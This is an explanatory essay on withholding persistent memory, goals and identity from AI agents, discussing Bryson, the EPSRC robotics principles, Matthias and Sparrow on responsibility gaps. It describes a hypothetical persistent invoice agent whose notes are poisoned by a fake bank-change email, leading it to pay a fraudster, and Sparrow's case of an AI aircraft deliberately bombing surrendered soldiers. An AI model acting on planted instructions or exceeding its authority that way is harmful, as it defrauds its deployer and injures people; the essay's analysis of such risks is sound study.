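# Withholding persistent agency from AI so that people stay responsible

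## What does it mean to withhold persistent agency from an AI system?

An AI system has persistent agency when it keeps memory, goals or an identity from one task to the next and can act on them over long periods. A system without it does each task when someone asks and carries nothing over to the next. Some writers want to withhold persistent agency from AI, or at least limit it, so that the people who build, own and use AI systems stay responsible for what those systems do.

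Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who writes on the ethics of AI, holds a related and better-known view. She argues that a society should never treat an AI system as a responsible party, partly because doing so helps the people behind it escape blame. Her view is about how people treat AI systems, whereas the proposal to withhold persistent agency is about building them without memory and continuity. It is easy to move from the first idea to the second, but whether that step is justified depends largely on where an AI system's persistence comes from.

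### One call to a language model

Most of these systems run on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that the developer sets during training. The model takes in text, generates an answer and stops. Using it normally doesn't change the weights, so the next call starts from the same model, whether it comes from the same user or a stranger. Engineers call such a system stateless.

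Chatbots appear to remember a conversation because the software around the model sends it the earlier messages each time. According to *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's documentation for programmers who use its Claude models, the interface is stateless by default, so the programmer's software must send the full history with every request. A programmer can include made-up replies in that history, and the model will answer as though it had given them.

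OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, likewise tells programmers that each text request is "independent and stateless". It also offers a conversation object, which stores an exchange under a durable identifier that a program can keep using across sessions, devices or jobs. OpenAI saves ordinary responses for 30 days by default, but this limit doesn't apply to items in a conversation object. Anthropic has a comparable feature in beta, but its threads expire five minutes after the last request. With both companies' features, a server stores the record and the model rereads it on every call.

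Enlarging a model's context window, the amount of text it can read in one call, does not give it persistent memory. Context windows have grown from about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) in early GPT models to 200,000 and more, but *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that this only enlarges working memory. A longer window provides no storage between sessions, no way to pick the relevant item out of months of history, and no control over deletion or access. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a model loses track of open files, half-made plans and working hypotheses when the window resets, unless something outside the model records them.

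So persistence is mostly something that somebody adds. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to identity, arguing that because the core model is stateless, the surrounding system has to rebuild any lasting identity from traces outside the model. A company can mostly avoid persistence by leaving out the parts that add it.

### Two versions of an invoice agent

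*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as a system that can perceive and act on an environment in a goal-directed and autonomous way. A language model becomes this kind of agent when software connects it to tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, and lets it use them to carry out a task.

A hypothetical firm wants an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. The firm is the deployer, the organisation that puts the AI system to work, and it buys the system from a developer.

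In Version A, a clerk opens an invoice and starts the agent. The agent reads the invoice, looks up the supplier in a ledger that the accounts staff maintain, and makes the payment under the clerk's login. The software then erases the agent's memory, and a clerk has to start the agent again for the next invoice.

In Version B, the firm switches the agent on once and leaves it running for months. The agent has its own login to the payment system, watches the inbox for invoices and keeps a file of notes on suppliers. In month one, it receives an email that seems to come from a regular supplier and announces a change of bank. The agent notes the new account number and marks the change as confirmed. Nobody at the firm reads the note. In month four, a genuine invoice from that supplier comes in, and the agent checks its notes and pays the new account, which belongs to a fraudster.

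Both versions run on the same model with the same weights. An episode is one run of an AI system, from the task someone gives it to the end of that task. Version A is a stateless design because nothing carries over from one episode to the next, while Version B is a persistent agent.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on such systems, explains why the difference matters for safety. If an agent resets, a designer can judge each episode separately, and an episode is safe if the current input is clean and the agent has permission for what it does. Version B would pass that test in month four, because the invoice was real and the login was valid, but the problem was in a record three months old. The survey lists this pattern among the characteristic dangers of persistence. Text that an attacker plants in one ordinary exchange can take effect long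 after the attacker has gone, and filtering today's input doesn't prevent this.

Under their test, an agent is "always-on" if it keeps an identity across restarts, maintains lasting records of its own that it can change, and uses those records in later actions. How long it runs each day doesn't matter. An agent that runs for a minute every morning and reads its notes is persistent, while one that runs all day but resets between requests is not.

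### What there is to withhold

Version B bundles together several features that a designer could grant or refuse one at a time.

The most obvious thing to withhold is stored memory, which means that the agent cannot read anything it wrote in an earlier episode. Records that a system writes and never reads again are inert, as Ding and colleagues point out, and do not make an agent persistent. The firm could therefore log every step that Version A takes, for its auditors, and Version A would still be stateless. Reading the supplier ledger does not change this, because people maintain the ledger and Version A cannot edit it. If Version A had permission to edit the ledger, the ledger would become its memory.

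A standing goal is an instruction that continues beyond any single task, such as "keep the suppliers paid" rather than "pay this invoice." It is usually stored in text that the software repeatedly sends to the model, or in a list of open tasks and deadlines. These lists go out of date, so an agent may resume a cancelled job or carry out an obligation whose conditions have changed since the agent accepted it. Withholding standing goals means that a person sets the goal of each episode, and that goal expires when the episode ends.

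Identity is messier, because the word covers two things. One is administrative, meaning an account, a password or digital key, and a set of permissions. Security engineers already have to decide whether this kind of identity should persist. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked companies whether the data that identify an agent should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and how to bind an agent's identity to that of the human who authorised it. The institute's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since released a summary of the comments and still invites more on its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. An agent without a lasting administrative identity would use the clerk's login, as Version A does,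 or receive a temporary key that expires when the task ends. Either arrangement can leave a payment traceable to a person.

The other kind of identity is closer to what people mean when they say that someone is the same person they dealt with last year. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) sets out five conditions for it in a conversational system, all necessary and none sufficient alone: memory that ranks what to keep, goals that hold up under pressure, the ability to notice and repair its own errors, a consistent voice, and a bounded role. A system can appear continuous by retrieving old notes even if nothing holds it to a stable role. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* raises a related worry, that an agent may state its name, role and constraints on separate occasions without ever having all of them active at once. By these standards, Version B has a login and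 stored records but may have no identity in the richer sense. Withholding that kind of identity would mean giving the system no lasting persona and not presenting it to suppliers as the same correspondent from month to month.

Version B also starts work unprompted. Ding and colleagues call the stored conditions that start such an agent "trigger state" and count them as another kind of lasting record. They stress that permission to act on a trigger may have lapsed by the time it fires. In a design without triggers, a person starts every run. A nightly timer is a borderline case because a person sets it but doesn't start each run.

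An agent might work for two weeks on one large task and carry nothing across an episode boundary, because it never reaches one. Ding and colleagues would still class it as episodic, since their definition doesn't consider how long an episode lasts. That definition seems insufficient for keeping people responsible, because over the two weeks the agent acts on conclusions it drew on day two, and whoever started it may have long since stopped watching. Anyone who wants to withhold persistence for the sake of responsibility therefore needs a cap on how much one episode may cover, as well as a wipe at the end. Version A already has such a cap, because an invoice is a small job.

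Pausing a long run does not achieve what ending it does. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, a paper on how the law might treat future AI persons, Alexander and Simon (2026) distinguish a switch that suspends a system and saves its weights and state from one that destroys the system. If the firm suspends Version B for a month and then resumes it, the agent still has its notes, including the false one.

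All of this sits outside the model, but some systems learn by changing the model's own weights, which is much harder to inspect. Ding and colleagues review research systems that do this by adjusting small add-on sets of weights while an agent works. Someone who finds a bad line in a notes file can delete it, but they found no system in this group that could trace a behaviour to the update that caused it and reverse that update without replaying the whole training history. Withholding this kind of learning means freezing the weights while the system is in use. The developer can still train and release a new model, so a frozen system also has a history. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), an essay on people who turn to language models for advice, places that history in training data, weights, safety policies and deployment practices, where institutions control it and outsiders struggle to trace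 it.

The payment itself persists in either version. A wipe at the end of the episode does not bring the money back.

### Agents, moral agents and responsibility

In ordinary English, an agent is often someone who can answer for what they do, which causes confusion here. Bryson's talk slides, *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, start from a much broader definition, in which an agent is any vector of change, including a chemical agent. Both versions of the invoice software have this bare agency, as does a solvent. Gabriel and colleagues' definition of an AI agent also requires goals and some autonomy, but it too leaves open whether anyone should blame the agent.

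A moral agent is something that a society holds responsible for its actions. A moral patient is something whose well-being a society holds itself responsible for. Most adults are both. Bryson uses parrots to show that the two roles can be separate. Parrots have their own societies and take part morally in human households, but they will never take part in human law. When Version B sends the money to the fraudster, it causes the loss in the way a corroded pipe causes a flood. Whether it is also a moral agent depends on how people treat it or ought to treat it.

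Someone is responsible for an outcome if others may properly blame or credit them for it, or call on them to answer for it. Bryson describes responsibility as a property that a society's moral agents assign to one another to uphold that society, and she adds that it implies a relationship between peers. Accountability is a society's capacity to trace responsibility to someone and make them answer. A society can lack accountability even when responsibility is clear. Suppose the firm's finance manager had told staff to skip the phone call that confirms a change of bank, and no record of the instruction survived. The manager would be responsible, but nobody could make them answer for it.

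Liability is the legal duty to pay for a harm or repair it, and an organisation can be liable whether or not any individual there deserves blame. Gabriel and colleagues describe how an Air Canada chatbot mistakenly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare in November 2022. In February 2024 a tribunal ruled that the promise bound the airline. The tribunal could require the airline to honour the fare without deciding what sort of agent the chatbot was.

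A responsibility gap is a harm done through a machine for which no person seems properly responsible. Version B shows how one could arise. The fraudster is guilty of the fraud, but somebody on the firm's side might also have been expected to stop it, and each candidate has an excuse. The clerks no longer handle invoices one by one, the manager who approved the login never saw the note, and the developer had never heard of the supplier. These excuses may be poor, since people can blame a firm for choosing to let software write its own instructions and reading none of them.

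### Status and capacities

Withholding persistent agency from an AI system can mean withholding a status or withholding capacities. People withhold the status when they refuse to treat the system as a responsible party, whatever it can do, and this does not change how the system is built. Withholding the capacities means building the system without the memory, goals or continuity that a responsible party would need, which does not by itself settle any question of blame or law.

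Continuity and responsibility are connected. If a human counsellor keeps making the same mistake, a patient can say so, blame the counsellor for past advice and expect better in future. *Irresponsible Counselors* says that a language model shows only statistical patterns across many calls, never the conduct of one individual, and calls statelessness a "conceptual barrier" to treating the model as a stable subject of responsibility. A system without continuity is therefore a poor candidate for that status, but continuity alone doesn't make a system a good candidate. Version B's notes file, for example, is hardly enough to make it responsible for its actions.

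Someone can therefore hold either view without the other. A finance director may be willing to run Version B with its notes while insisting that the firm answers for every payment, which grants the capacities but withholds the status. A security engineer may refuse to run Version B because of the risk of planted notes, and have no opinion on whether an AI system could ever bear responsibility. A third person may think that a sufficiently continuous and self-governing machine would deserve standing of its own, and for that reason want nobody to build one.

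Alexander and Simon allow for that third person. They neither advocate nor oppose building such systems, and they urge people to separate the question of whether to build them from the question of what the law should do if someone does. In their terms, a ban might be plan A and a legal regime for AI persons plan B. They judge that today's language models do not meet the usual criteria for natural personhood, which they give as sentience and the capacity for self-governance.

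Their paper also raises a disagreement about whether a society can choose to withhold the status. They note that the law has corporate persons, which a state creates and may dissolve, and natural persons, whose personhood a state only recognises. They are writing about rights, but the same distinction applies to responsibility. Under Bryson's definitions, a society assigns moral agency, so declining to assign it to software is a policy, open to argument like any other. If moral agency instead depends on what a being can understand and govern in itself, then refusing it to a machine with those capacities would be an error, and the dependable way to keep the status from AI is never to build them. Alexander and Simon warn that a gap between a being's legal status and the status that it and many people think it should have can end in conflict.

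Bryson's own position also covers design. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2018) she concludes that "We are therefore obliged not to build AI we are obliged to." The obligation falls on the builders, and it concerns AI as a moral patient, something people would owe care to. Saying that an AI system should have no memory of last month's invoices goes further than that sentence does.

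## Why does Joanna Bryson say AI should never be made a responsible agent?

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) argued that robots are tools people own, and that nobody should describe them as persons or hold them legally or morally responsible for what they do. She used "robot" to mean any artificial thing in the real world that turns perception into action. That includes a digital assistant that only listens and talks, and would include both versions of the invoice agent.

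Her 2018 paper argues more carefully for the same conclusion. Across the two works, her argument is roughly as follows. A society decides both who counts as a moral agent and what its members may build. People make AI systems on purpose, and people who make something on purpose are responsible for what it does. If a society let the machine take the blame, the people behind it would have less reason to be careful. Nobody has shown a benefit that would make up for this, so a society should neither treat AI as responsible nor build AI that would deserve to be treated that way.

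### Choosing the status and choosing the machine

Bryson uses "ethics" to mean all the behaviour that maintains a society, including behaviour that distinguishes it from other societies. She admits that this is a radical use of the word. Under this definition, communities assign moral status, and they have assigned it widely. Her examples of things that people already feel obliged to protect include copies of the Koran, the US flag and the idea of liberty. People therefore have to ask what status they should give a robot and who would benefit, because scientists could not discover the correct status.

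People can decide only how to treat a wild animal, but with AI they also decide what it is like. Bryson thinks that even philosophers who agree that societies construct moral status have neglected this second choice, because they ask how we should regard a robot of a certain kind and forget to ask whether anyone should make one.

If ethics is whatever maintains a society, then even a brutal society has an ethics. Bryson accepts this awkward consequence, and says the Nazis had an ethics too. She thinks we can still compare societies if we name the measure, such as how egalitarian they are. Her conclusion about AI therefore depends on the two measures she picks. A moral system should be coherent, which includes not demanding the impossible, and it should change existing norms as little as it can. She calls the preference for small changes "admittedly less definitive", and models it on the way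 common law builds on precedent. Someone who thinks that a capacity for suffering gives a being a claim on us, whatever its society believes, will disagree with her here, though they might still accept much of what she says about what to build.

### Authorship

In 2010 Bryson wrote that people determine a robot's goals and behaviour, either directly or by specifying how it acquires its intelligence. However many steps are involved, they trace back to someone's decision to make the robot. She therefore applies the ordinary rule for tools. The operator is usually at fault when a tool causes damage, but can sue the manufacturer if the tool failed because it was poorly made.

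Parents are also responsible for the beings they bring into the world, but only for some years. Bryson explains that children demand agency as they grow, that it becomes harder to refuse and safer to grant, and that they eventually become the adults who make up society. Companies, by contrast, tend to sell AI in its final form, such as a search engine or a car. Bryson doubts that a society could sustain itself if it delegated responsibility to things that people can specify, build, buy and sell.

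A reader of Bryson's blog post *Robots don't threaten, but may be useful threats* objected that there is no real break between evolution and engineering, since his genes made him, he makes machines, and nobody was ever in charge of the process. Bryson replied there that humans have indeed never fully controlled or understood their own culture and biology, but she denied that ignorance removes responsibility. She argued that people build things deliberately, in a civilisation that already has words like "just" and "ought", and that choosing to do nothing is also a choice.

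A more technical worry is that developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line, so a system may do things they did not expect. Bryson replied in 2018 that engineers understand the optimisation behind machine learning well enough for "moral clarity", that they have established methods for testing a system before release, and that designers remain responsible for surprising effects. This is persuasive for a product that behaves in use much as it did in testing, but less so for Version B of the invoice agent, which acted on a note that did not exist when the developer tested the model. Still, her case rests on people's control over making and releasing a system, not on their ability to predict what it will do. She says that people have "perfect control over when and how a robot is created", and a firm still decides whether to switch on a system it can't predict.

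### Taking a moral action without being responsible for it

Bryson does not argue that AI is too simple to act morally. In 2018 she proposed that an individual takes a moral action when it meets three conditions:

1. The situation leaves it more than one possible action.
2. Its society regards at least one of those actions as more socially beneficial than the others.
3. It can recognise which action is socially beneficial, or at least socially approved, and can act on that.

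Bryson chose the conditions to include other species. Primates punish group members who hide food, and a dog can be good or bad if it knows the household's rules and could have done otherwise. Engineers can also build software that meets the conditions. Version B could pay a supplier's new account or hold the payment and ask a clerk. The firm prefers that it ask, and a designer could train it to recognise when asking is right. If it asks, it has taken a moral action under Bryson's conditions.

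The firm is still responsible, because in Bryson's scheme an agent is responsible only if a moral community recognises it as such. Small children and pets can know that they could have done better, but the law in most rich countries holds neither responsible. She treats the ability to tell right from wrong as a separate matter from whether something should answer for the result.

She then asks, as what she calls a trick question, whether it would be moral to build a machine that would, of its own volition, choose anything but the most moral action. She borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we call people free when their behaviour is so complex that we have no better way to explain it. So we could sensibly say that a machine acted of its own volition only if somebody had made its workings too obscure to predict. If the machine did what its makers intended, they are responsible,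 as they would be with any tool. If they obscured its workings, they are still responsible, because deliberately blinding themselves to the outcome is wilful negligence.

The dilemma leaves out makers who took every reasonable care and still could not have foreseen the harm. Bryson draws analogies with drivers, dog owners and parents, who bear at least some responsibility when they lose control of what is in their charge, even if the penalty is lighter than for deliberate harm. The analogies work well when somebody was careless, but when nobody was, the responsibility that remains looks more like liability than blame. A society may well want liability in those cases, but her argument seems to promise more than that.

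### The moral hazard

Bryson objects to making AI a responsible party largely because she thinks it would create a moral hazard, in which people can take risks or cut corners while someone else bears the consequences. In 2018 she gave the example of a corporation that replaces its staff with automation and then places responsibility for the decision on the automation. She also imagined citizens blaming a robot, rather than a politician, for unnecessary deaths in a war. She dislikes the phrase "killer robots" because she thinks it protects the people and organisations that are the real moral actors. She opposes legal personhood for AI partly because of the moral hazard it would create.

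In 2010 some roboticists were suggesting that battlefield robots might make more ethical decisions than soldiers. Bryson accepted using AI to improve human decisions, but she objected to saying that the AI made them. She compared letting people blame the robot to blaming "bad apples" among the privates at Abu Ghraib, the Iraqi prison where US soldiers abused detainees. Some of the privates may have been culpable, but she placed ultimate responsibility on the chain of command that created their environment. She also saw no technical reason to expect moral agency from a mobile gun when nobody expects it from a cash machine or a dishwasher.

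Bryson gives the everyday example of an unstaffed railway station. It usually works well and may sell tickets in more languages than a small rural station with staff would. But when a train misses its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or find the passengers a taxi to the airport. The company saves on wages, and it also becomes responsible only for the service a machine can provide, rather than what a person could reasonably do.

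This example shows something slightly different from what she intends. Nobody ever called the ticket machine a moral agent, but the passengers were stranded anyway. So automation can weaken accountability even where a society firmly refuses to treat machines as responsible agents, and that refusal is at most part of a remedy. Her cases are also only illustrations, so they don't show how often people blame a machine instead of its owner. She seems aware that more is needed. In her recent work with Chris Schmitz on public administration, she calls for clear and just human lines of accountability (Bryson, 2026).

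### What would change her mind

Bryson weighs this hazard against the possible gains from giving AI moral status. Some people would enjoy making something they owe duties to, and some hope to live on through their creations. She gives these gains little weight. She thinks every human value, from aesthetics to winning, comes from our history as apes, so she sees no coherent reason to hand our goals over to machines that would soon develop preferences of their own.

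Bryson finds one argument for treating AI as a moral agent persuasive. An intelligence might become so complex and opaque that this was the simplest way to control it, and its benefits might outweigh what people lost by giving up some responsibility. But she says nobody has demonstrated this, and a society should not give up responsibility on speculation. She responds similarly to the theory that useful human-level AI would need pain and social striving. Even if someone proved it, she would want society to stop, take counsel and legislate on how much moral status to allow, rather than conclude that people had to accept AI agents as moral subjects.

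In 2018, Bryson therefore held a strong presumption against making AI a responsible agent, which evidence could in principle overturn. "Never" fits better with her 2010 writing about weapons, where she said people could never ethically give up responsibility for directing the taking of lives.

### The AI's own welfare

Bryson is also concerned for the AI systems that people might build, though critics often read her as caring only about humans. In 2018 she replied that Gunkel and Prescott, two critics discussed below, had both overlooked this concern. If engineers could make a machine that longed for status and feared injury, humiliation or extinction, she thinks it would be wrong to put it into the world to compete with us. On this view, designers can avoid the problem by leaving out motives that involve suffering, so people don't need to settle whether a machine could have conscious experience.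 Not building such a machine wrongs nobody, unless one believes that beings that don't exist have rights.

Bryson also argues that whoever manufactures something will own it and then sell it, and since owning a person is wrong, nobody should manufacture persons. In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, Bryson (2016) explained that she expects the law to treat any manufactured robot as property, and concluded that manufacturers shouldn't make robots person-like. She isn't proposing to demote person-like robots that already exist. Asked about the artificial workers of science fiction, Bryson (2015) answered in *clones should not be slaves* that the beings in *Blade Runner* are modified clones, which would inherit the troubles that apes have with subordination. She said that owning them would be unethical and would damage them permanently.

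The weak point in Bryson's argument is her claim that ownership of AI is inevitable. She holds that norms are choices, so a society could decide that some manufactured beings belong to nobody. Her description of ownership as a "political and economic reality" is a reasonable prediction of how companies would behave, and her preference for small changes to existing norms gives her a reason not to rewrite property law, but neither shows that a society couldn't rewrite it.

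Philosophers disagree about whether it is acceptable to design a being that wants to serve. Steve Petersen defends the idea, even for artificial persons, because he thinks a being who truly wanted to do our laundry would have a good life by its own standards. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that an AI with human-like moral standing should have enough self-respect to give its own interests their proper weight, and that designers would wrong it by making it cheerfully ready to sacrifice itself for a trivial human purpose.

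Bryson avoids most of this dispute because she thinks nobody should build the being that Petersen describes. But part of her reassurance comes close to what worries Schwitzgebel and Garza. She wrote in 2010 that a robot can't mind being frustrated unless somebody programs it to find frustration distressing, and added in 2018 that designers can remove the unpleasant side of subservience. This is harmless if the robot has no moral standing, but if it has standing for some other reason, such as an ability to reflect on its own life, removing its resentment leaves the wrong in place and makes it harder to see.

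So her reply works only if a machine without distress also has no claim on us. To prove that people can build such machines, she pointed in 2018 to systems that play chess, refrigerate food and wash clothes, none of which suffers. Language models are a harder case because they imitate a great deal of human writing about fear and resentment. Their own statements can't settle whether they suffer, since Bryson herself treats their output as predictions from their data.

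### The word "slave"

Bryson chose the notorious title "Robots Should Be Slaves" after two earlier attempts to get attention for the argument, the first titled "Just an Artifact". In the 1990s she had worked on a humanoid robot with a torso and a head that had cameras for eyes. It didn't function, but visitors kept telling her that unplugging it would be unethical. She told the podcaster Eric Molinsky, in *The Robot Uprising*, that she now regrets the title because nothing can break the association between slaves and people who are owned.

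Bryson tries to block that reading in the chapter itself, explaining that she means robots should be "servants you own", not "people you own". She claims that having servants is useful provided nobody dehumanises anyone, that a robot can be a servant without being a person, that it is right for people to own robots, and that it would be wrong to let people think their robots are persons. She had assumed that everyone agrees humans can't be slaves, so the title would plainly assert that robots aren't human. By March 2016 she had stopped using the line in talks. She still defended the reasoning some years later, in an interview with the science writer Bennie Mols shortly before she moved to Berlin. She said we shouldn't want robots to be human, because people buy and sell them.

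David Gunkel, a philosopher who writes on robot rights, has argued this point the longest. The reviewer of his 2012 book in Conscious Entities' *moral machines thinking otherwise* (2012) reported that Gunkel gently rejects Bryson's argument, and added that slaves are by definition people, so the word "slave" begs the question. In the abstract of a later chapter on why robots should not be slaves, posted on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), Gunkel points out that Roman slaves had a status somewhere between thing and person, and he calls the modern proposals "Slavery 2.0".

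Bryson's reply partly answers this. She classes robots entirely as things, with no in-between category, and asks manufacturers to keep them that way. Gunkel has also sorted the debate by whether robots can have rights and whether they should, which the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2017) sets out as a grid of four positions. Bryson fits best under "can but should not". The blog's author thinks the interesting question is whether we should create robots that could have rights, if we can, and Bryson answers that question.

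Gregory Hampton, who teaches literature at Howard University, makes an objection that is harder for Bryson to answer. He told Molinsky that defenders of slavery in the United States also said that slaves were not human and not intelligent. When Molinsky replied that robots really aren't human, Hampton said that this makes no difference, because people who treat a thing like a slave will develop the habits of slaveholders, whatever the thing is. Bryson can't answer this by showing that robots lack feelings, because the objection is about the effect on the owners.

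Bryson takes seriously an older argument, associated with Kant, that mistreating something human-like may teach us to mistreat humans. She thinks people can prevent this either by treating the machine as human or by making it obvious that it isn't. She prefers the second, and in 2010 she advised against human-like bodies where designers can avoid them. She also wanted owners to be able to see the robot's program as well as its social interface. This works only if people who know that something is a machine stop responding to it as a person.

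### The Principles of Robotics

Bryson helped to turn these ideas into guidance. In September 2010 two British research councils held a retreat on robotics, and the participants drafted five rules for the people who design, sell and use robots. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) published them online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, later reprinted them with their commentary. In substance they are:

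1. Robots are tools with many uses, and outside national security nobody should design one whose only or main purpose is to injure or kill people.
2. "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." People should design and operate robots to comply with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy, as far as is practicable.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should use processes that assure safety and security.
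4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Their machine nature should be transparent, and designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The drafters were partly correcting the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose laws tell robots how to behave, by addressing their own rules to people. Boden and colleagues wrote that if a robot breaks the law, the responsibility will always lie with one or more human beings, who may be designers, owners or users. They wanted something like Britain's register of car keepers, so that somebody could stop a robot that was causing harm and the people it had hurt could seek compensation. An injured person could start with the register, and existing rules could then divide the liability between, say, a designer and a user who had modified the robot.

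Politics shaped the rules. The research councils feared that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and the national security exception was a compromise with a government that already used robots as weapons. Bryson recalls that none of the co-authors she had spoken to was entirely happy with the result. Although the rules are not law, she considers them real policy, and a British standard on robot ethics has incorporated them.

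In the case of the invoice agent, an unpaid supplier could learn from a register that the firm answers for Version B, but it wouldn't show the firm which of its staff should have read the note about the new bank account. A similar concern seems to be behind a criticism by Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*. She accepts that the rules make humans responsible, but says we need to understand how replacing human agency with robotic agency may affect the way people attribute responsibility. Existing law and ethics may need to be developed for that. Bryson hoped that existing laws would be adequate because robots are like other manufactured goods, and that hope is safest for robots that do resemble other goods.

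The psychologist Tony Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, objected to the rules on different grounds. He accepted that most robots are currently little more than tools, but said that new kinds of entity are coming that will combine properties of tools with psychological capacities. He described robots as "liminal", meaning that they are neither living things nor simply mechanical. He also cited evidence that people treat robots as more than tools, however clear it is that they are machines.

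Bryson had already answered something like the claim about what robots are. She argued that the rules recommend good practice and don't define what is possible, and that if AI ever did change what it means to be a machine, telling users about the change would still satisfy the rule on transparency. This is fair as far as it goes, but the flat statement that a robot is never legally responsible for anything doesn't have that flexibility. That statement rests on her argument about who should answer for what people make, which Prescott's point about psychological capacities doesn't directly address.

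His point about perception is more damaging to her argument, because she relied on transparency to address both attachment and Hampton's worry. Some evidence supports her. In a small pilot with a humanoid robot, which Bryson reports in the slides of her 2026 keynote, information about how the robot worked improved people's understanding of it, made it seem less autonomous and increased their sense of human control. But Bryson has also written that she increasingly doubted a prediction she and Philip Kime made in the late 1990s, that experience with robots would cure people of ascribing moral agency to them. When a video of an engineer shoving a Boston Dynamics robot upset viewers, she told Molinsky that her intellectual response was admiration but her gut response was the same as everyone else's. If an expert feels this, transparency probably can't remove the feeling. The transparency rule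 may still be enough for its narrower purpose of letting people make informed decisions about their money and attention while the feeling persists.

### The 2026 table, and what she says about memory

Bryson returned to the question in May 2026 in *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, a keynote at a Cyprus conference on autonomous agents. One slide, headed "Robots Are Not Peers", sorts humans, companies, animals and machines by whether they can know and execute the law and whether they are both unique and vulnerable.

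| | Unique and vulnerable | Not unique, or not vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| **Can know and execute the law** | Rights and obligations: most humans, many corporations | Neither rights nor welfare: intelligent law systems, shell companies |
| **Cannot know or cannot execute the law** | Welfare: humans who lack the understanding, animals, badly designed AI (e.g. with no autosave) | Neither rights nor welfare: most artefacts, "other stuff" |

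In Bryson's scheme, even a program that could apply the whole legal code would be in the same category as the shell company, because it could be copied or restored and so has nothing to lose. On the same slides, she describes trust, like responsibility, as a relationship between peers, and defines it as leaving someone free to let you down. She recommends holding powerful organisations accountable instead of trusting them, and she regards AI as a product of such organisations.

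The slide's entry about autosave implies, though it isn't stated there, that Bryson sees backing up an AI system as part of keeping it out of the moral community. An AI with no backup is unique and can be destroyed, so it acquires a claim to welfare, and she blames the designer for that. If such a system could also know and execute the law, it would belong in the same category as most humans.

Bryson has said this consistently. In 2010 she wanted a wireless network to back up a robot's brain continuously to another site, and manufacturers to mass-produce interchangeable bodies. Nobody should then hesitate to save a human rather than a robot from a burning building, because the robot could carry on in a new body with its memories and experience. Her 2013 conference slides, *We're Already Succeeding & It's Already Scary / Wonderful*, list autosave and off-site backup among the things that "we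 get to decide". In 2016 she summarized the idea as "backed-up minds, mass-produced bodies".

These arguments don't require machines to be stateless. A robot that can resume its old life in a new body, with its memories intact, is a persistent agent. In 2018 Bryson used "conscious" for a system that can act on memories of individual events, and she said that this implied no moral status. She worries about memory in that paper only when it is combined with motivation, in an imagined society where designers have given robots enough of both to organise themselves as a trade union might. She would leave out the motivation. In 2010 she suggested that a robot with no goals except those it takes from its owner could count as an extension of the owner's mind, and that idea does not require the robot to forget.

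Bryson and her co-authors do favour one limit on what machines keep. In their commentary on the second rule, Boden and colleagues say that data a care robot collects about a vulnerable person should be kept only for a limited time. Their reason is to protect that person's privacy, and they don't connect the limit with keeping anyone responsible.

A stateless design would also meet Bryson's test of replaceability, since Version A has no history for a fire to destroy. Her complaint about missing autosave applies mainly to systems that accumulate something they could lose. Her argument therefore allows either version of the invoice agent, provided that Version B is backed up. Those backups would preserve the false note about the supplier's bank account, because she wants them to make the machine replaceable, not to check what it has learned.

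Bryson does object to how people now use agents. In the abstract of the keynote, she describes experienced builders of agents gaping in horror as ordinary users hand over passwords and credit cards to systems that "no one has validated". That criticism would apply to Version B from the day the firm gave it a login, before it had written any notes.

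## What does meaningful human control require of a system?

Bryson holds the makers of a machine responsible for what it does, even if they could not have predicted it. Andreas Matthias had already argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this can be unjust. He started from the idea that people are responsible for a machine only as far as they control it. A manual tells the operator what a device will do in normal use, and an operator who runs it within those limits takes on responsibility for the results. For example, the person who lights a candle is at fault if it burns down the house, but the manufacturer is at fault if it explodes.

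Machines that learn while they work don't fit this rule. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that records a video image of each stretch of ground it crosses and an estimate of how hard the crossing was. It uses these records to choose routes over similar-looking ground, and one day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command it to go there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and the code correct, because the records that led to the accident did not exist until the vehicle reached Mars. Matthias concludes that in such cases nobody has enough control to be responsible.

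One of the earliest examples of a responsibility gap involves a machine acting on its own stored memories. The same account also gives other causes. Nobody can read what a neural network has learned, even after training, and engineers can only test it from outside. Some machines also work where no human expert is available to check them, such as a program it describes for diagnosing lung cancer in remote areas.

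Matthias thinks society has to face the responsibility gap because he considers it unrealistic to give up machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. The lifts in a ninety-floor tower, for example, have to adapt when a conference fills floor 34 for a week, and a system that learns by trial and error will make errors.

His argument works better for blame than for liability. He mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, but a court can order a firm to pay without finding that anyone there could have prevented the harm. He concedes in a footnote that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling a system without properly advertising its dangers. The same reasoning applies more widely than he suggests, because people make many decisions before an accident, including the decision to let the machine keep learning while in use.

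The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a related argument about weapons. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under AI control that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would be charged with a war crime, but Sparrow can't find anyone to try for it:

- **The programmers** may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, it may also make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged, and Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home.
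- **The commanding officer** accepted a risk by sending the weapon out, as officers do when they fire long-range artillery. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer did not choose them.
- **The machine** is a proper object of punishment only if it can suffer in a way that would move us as human suffering does.

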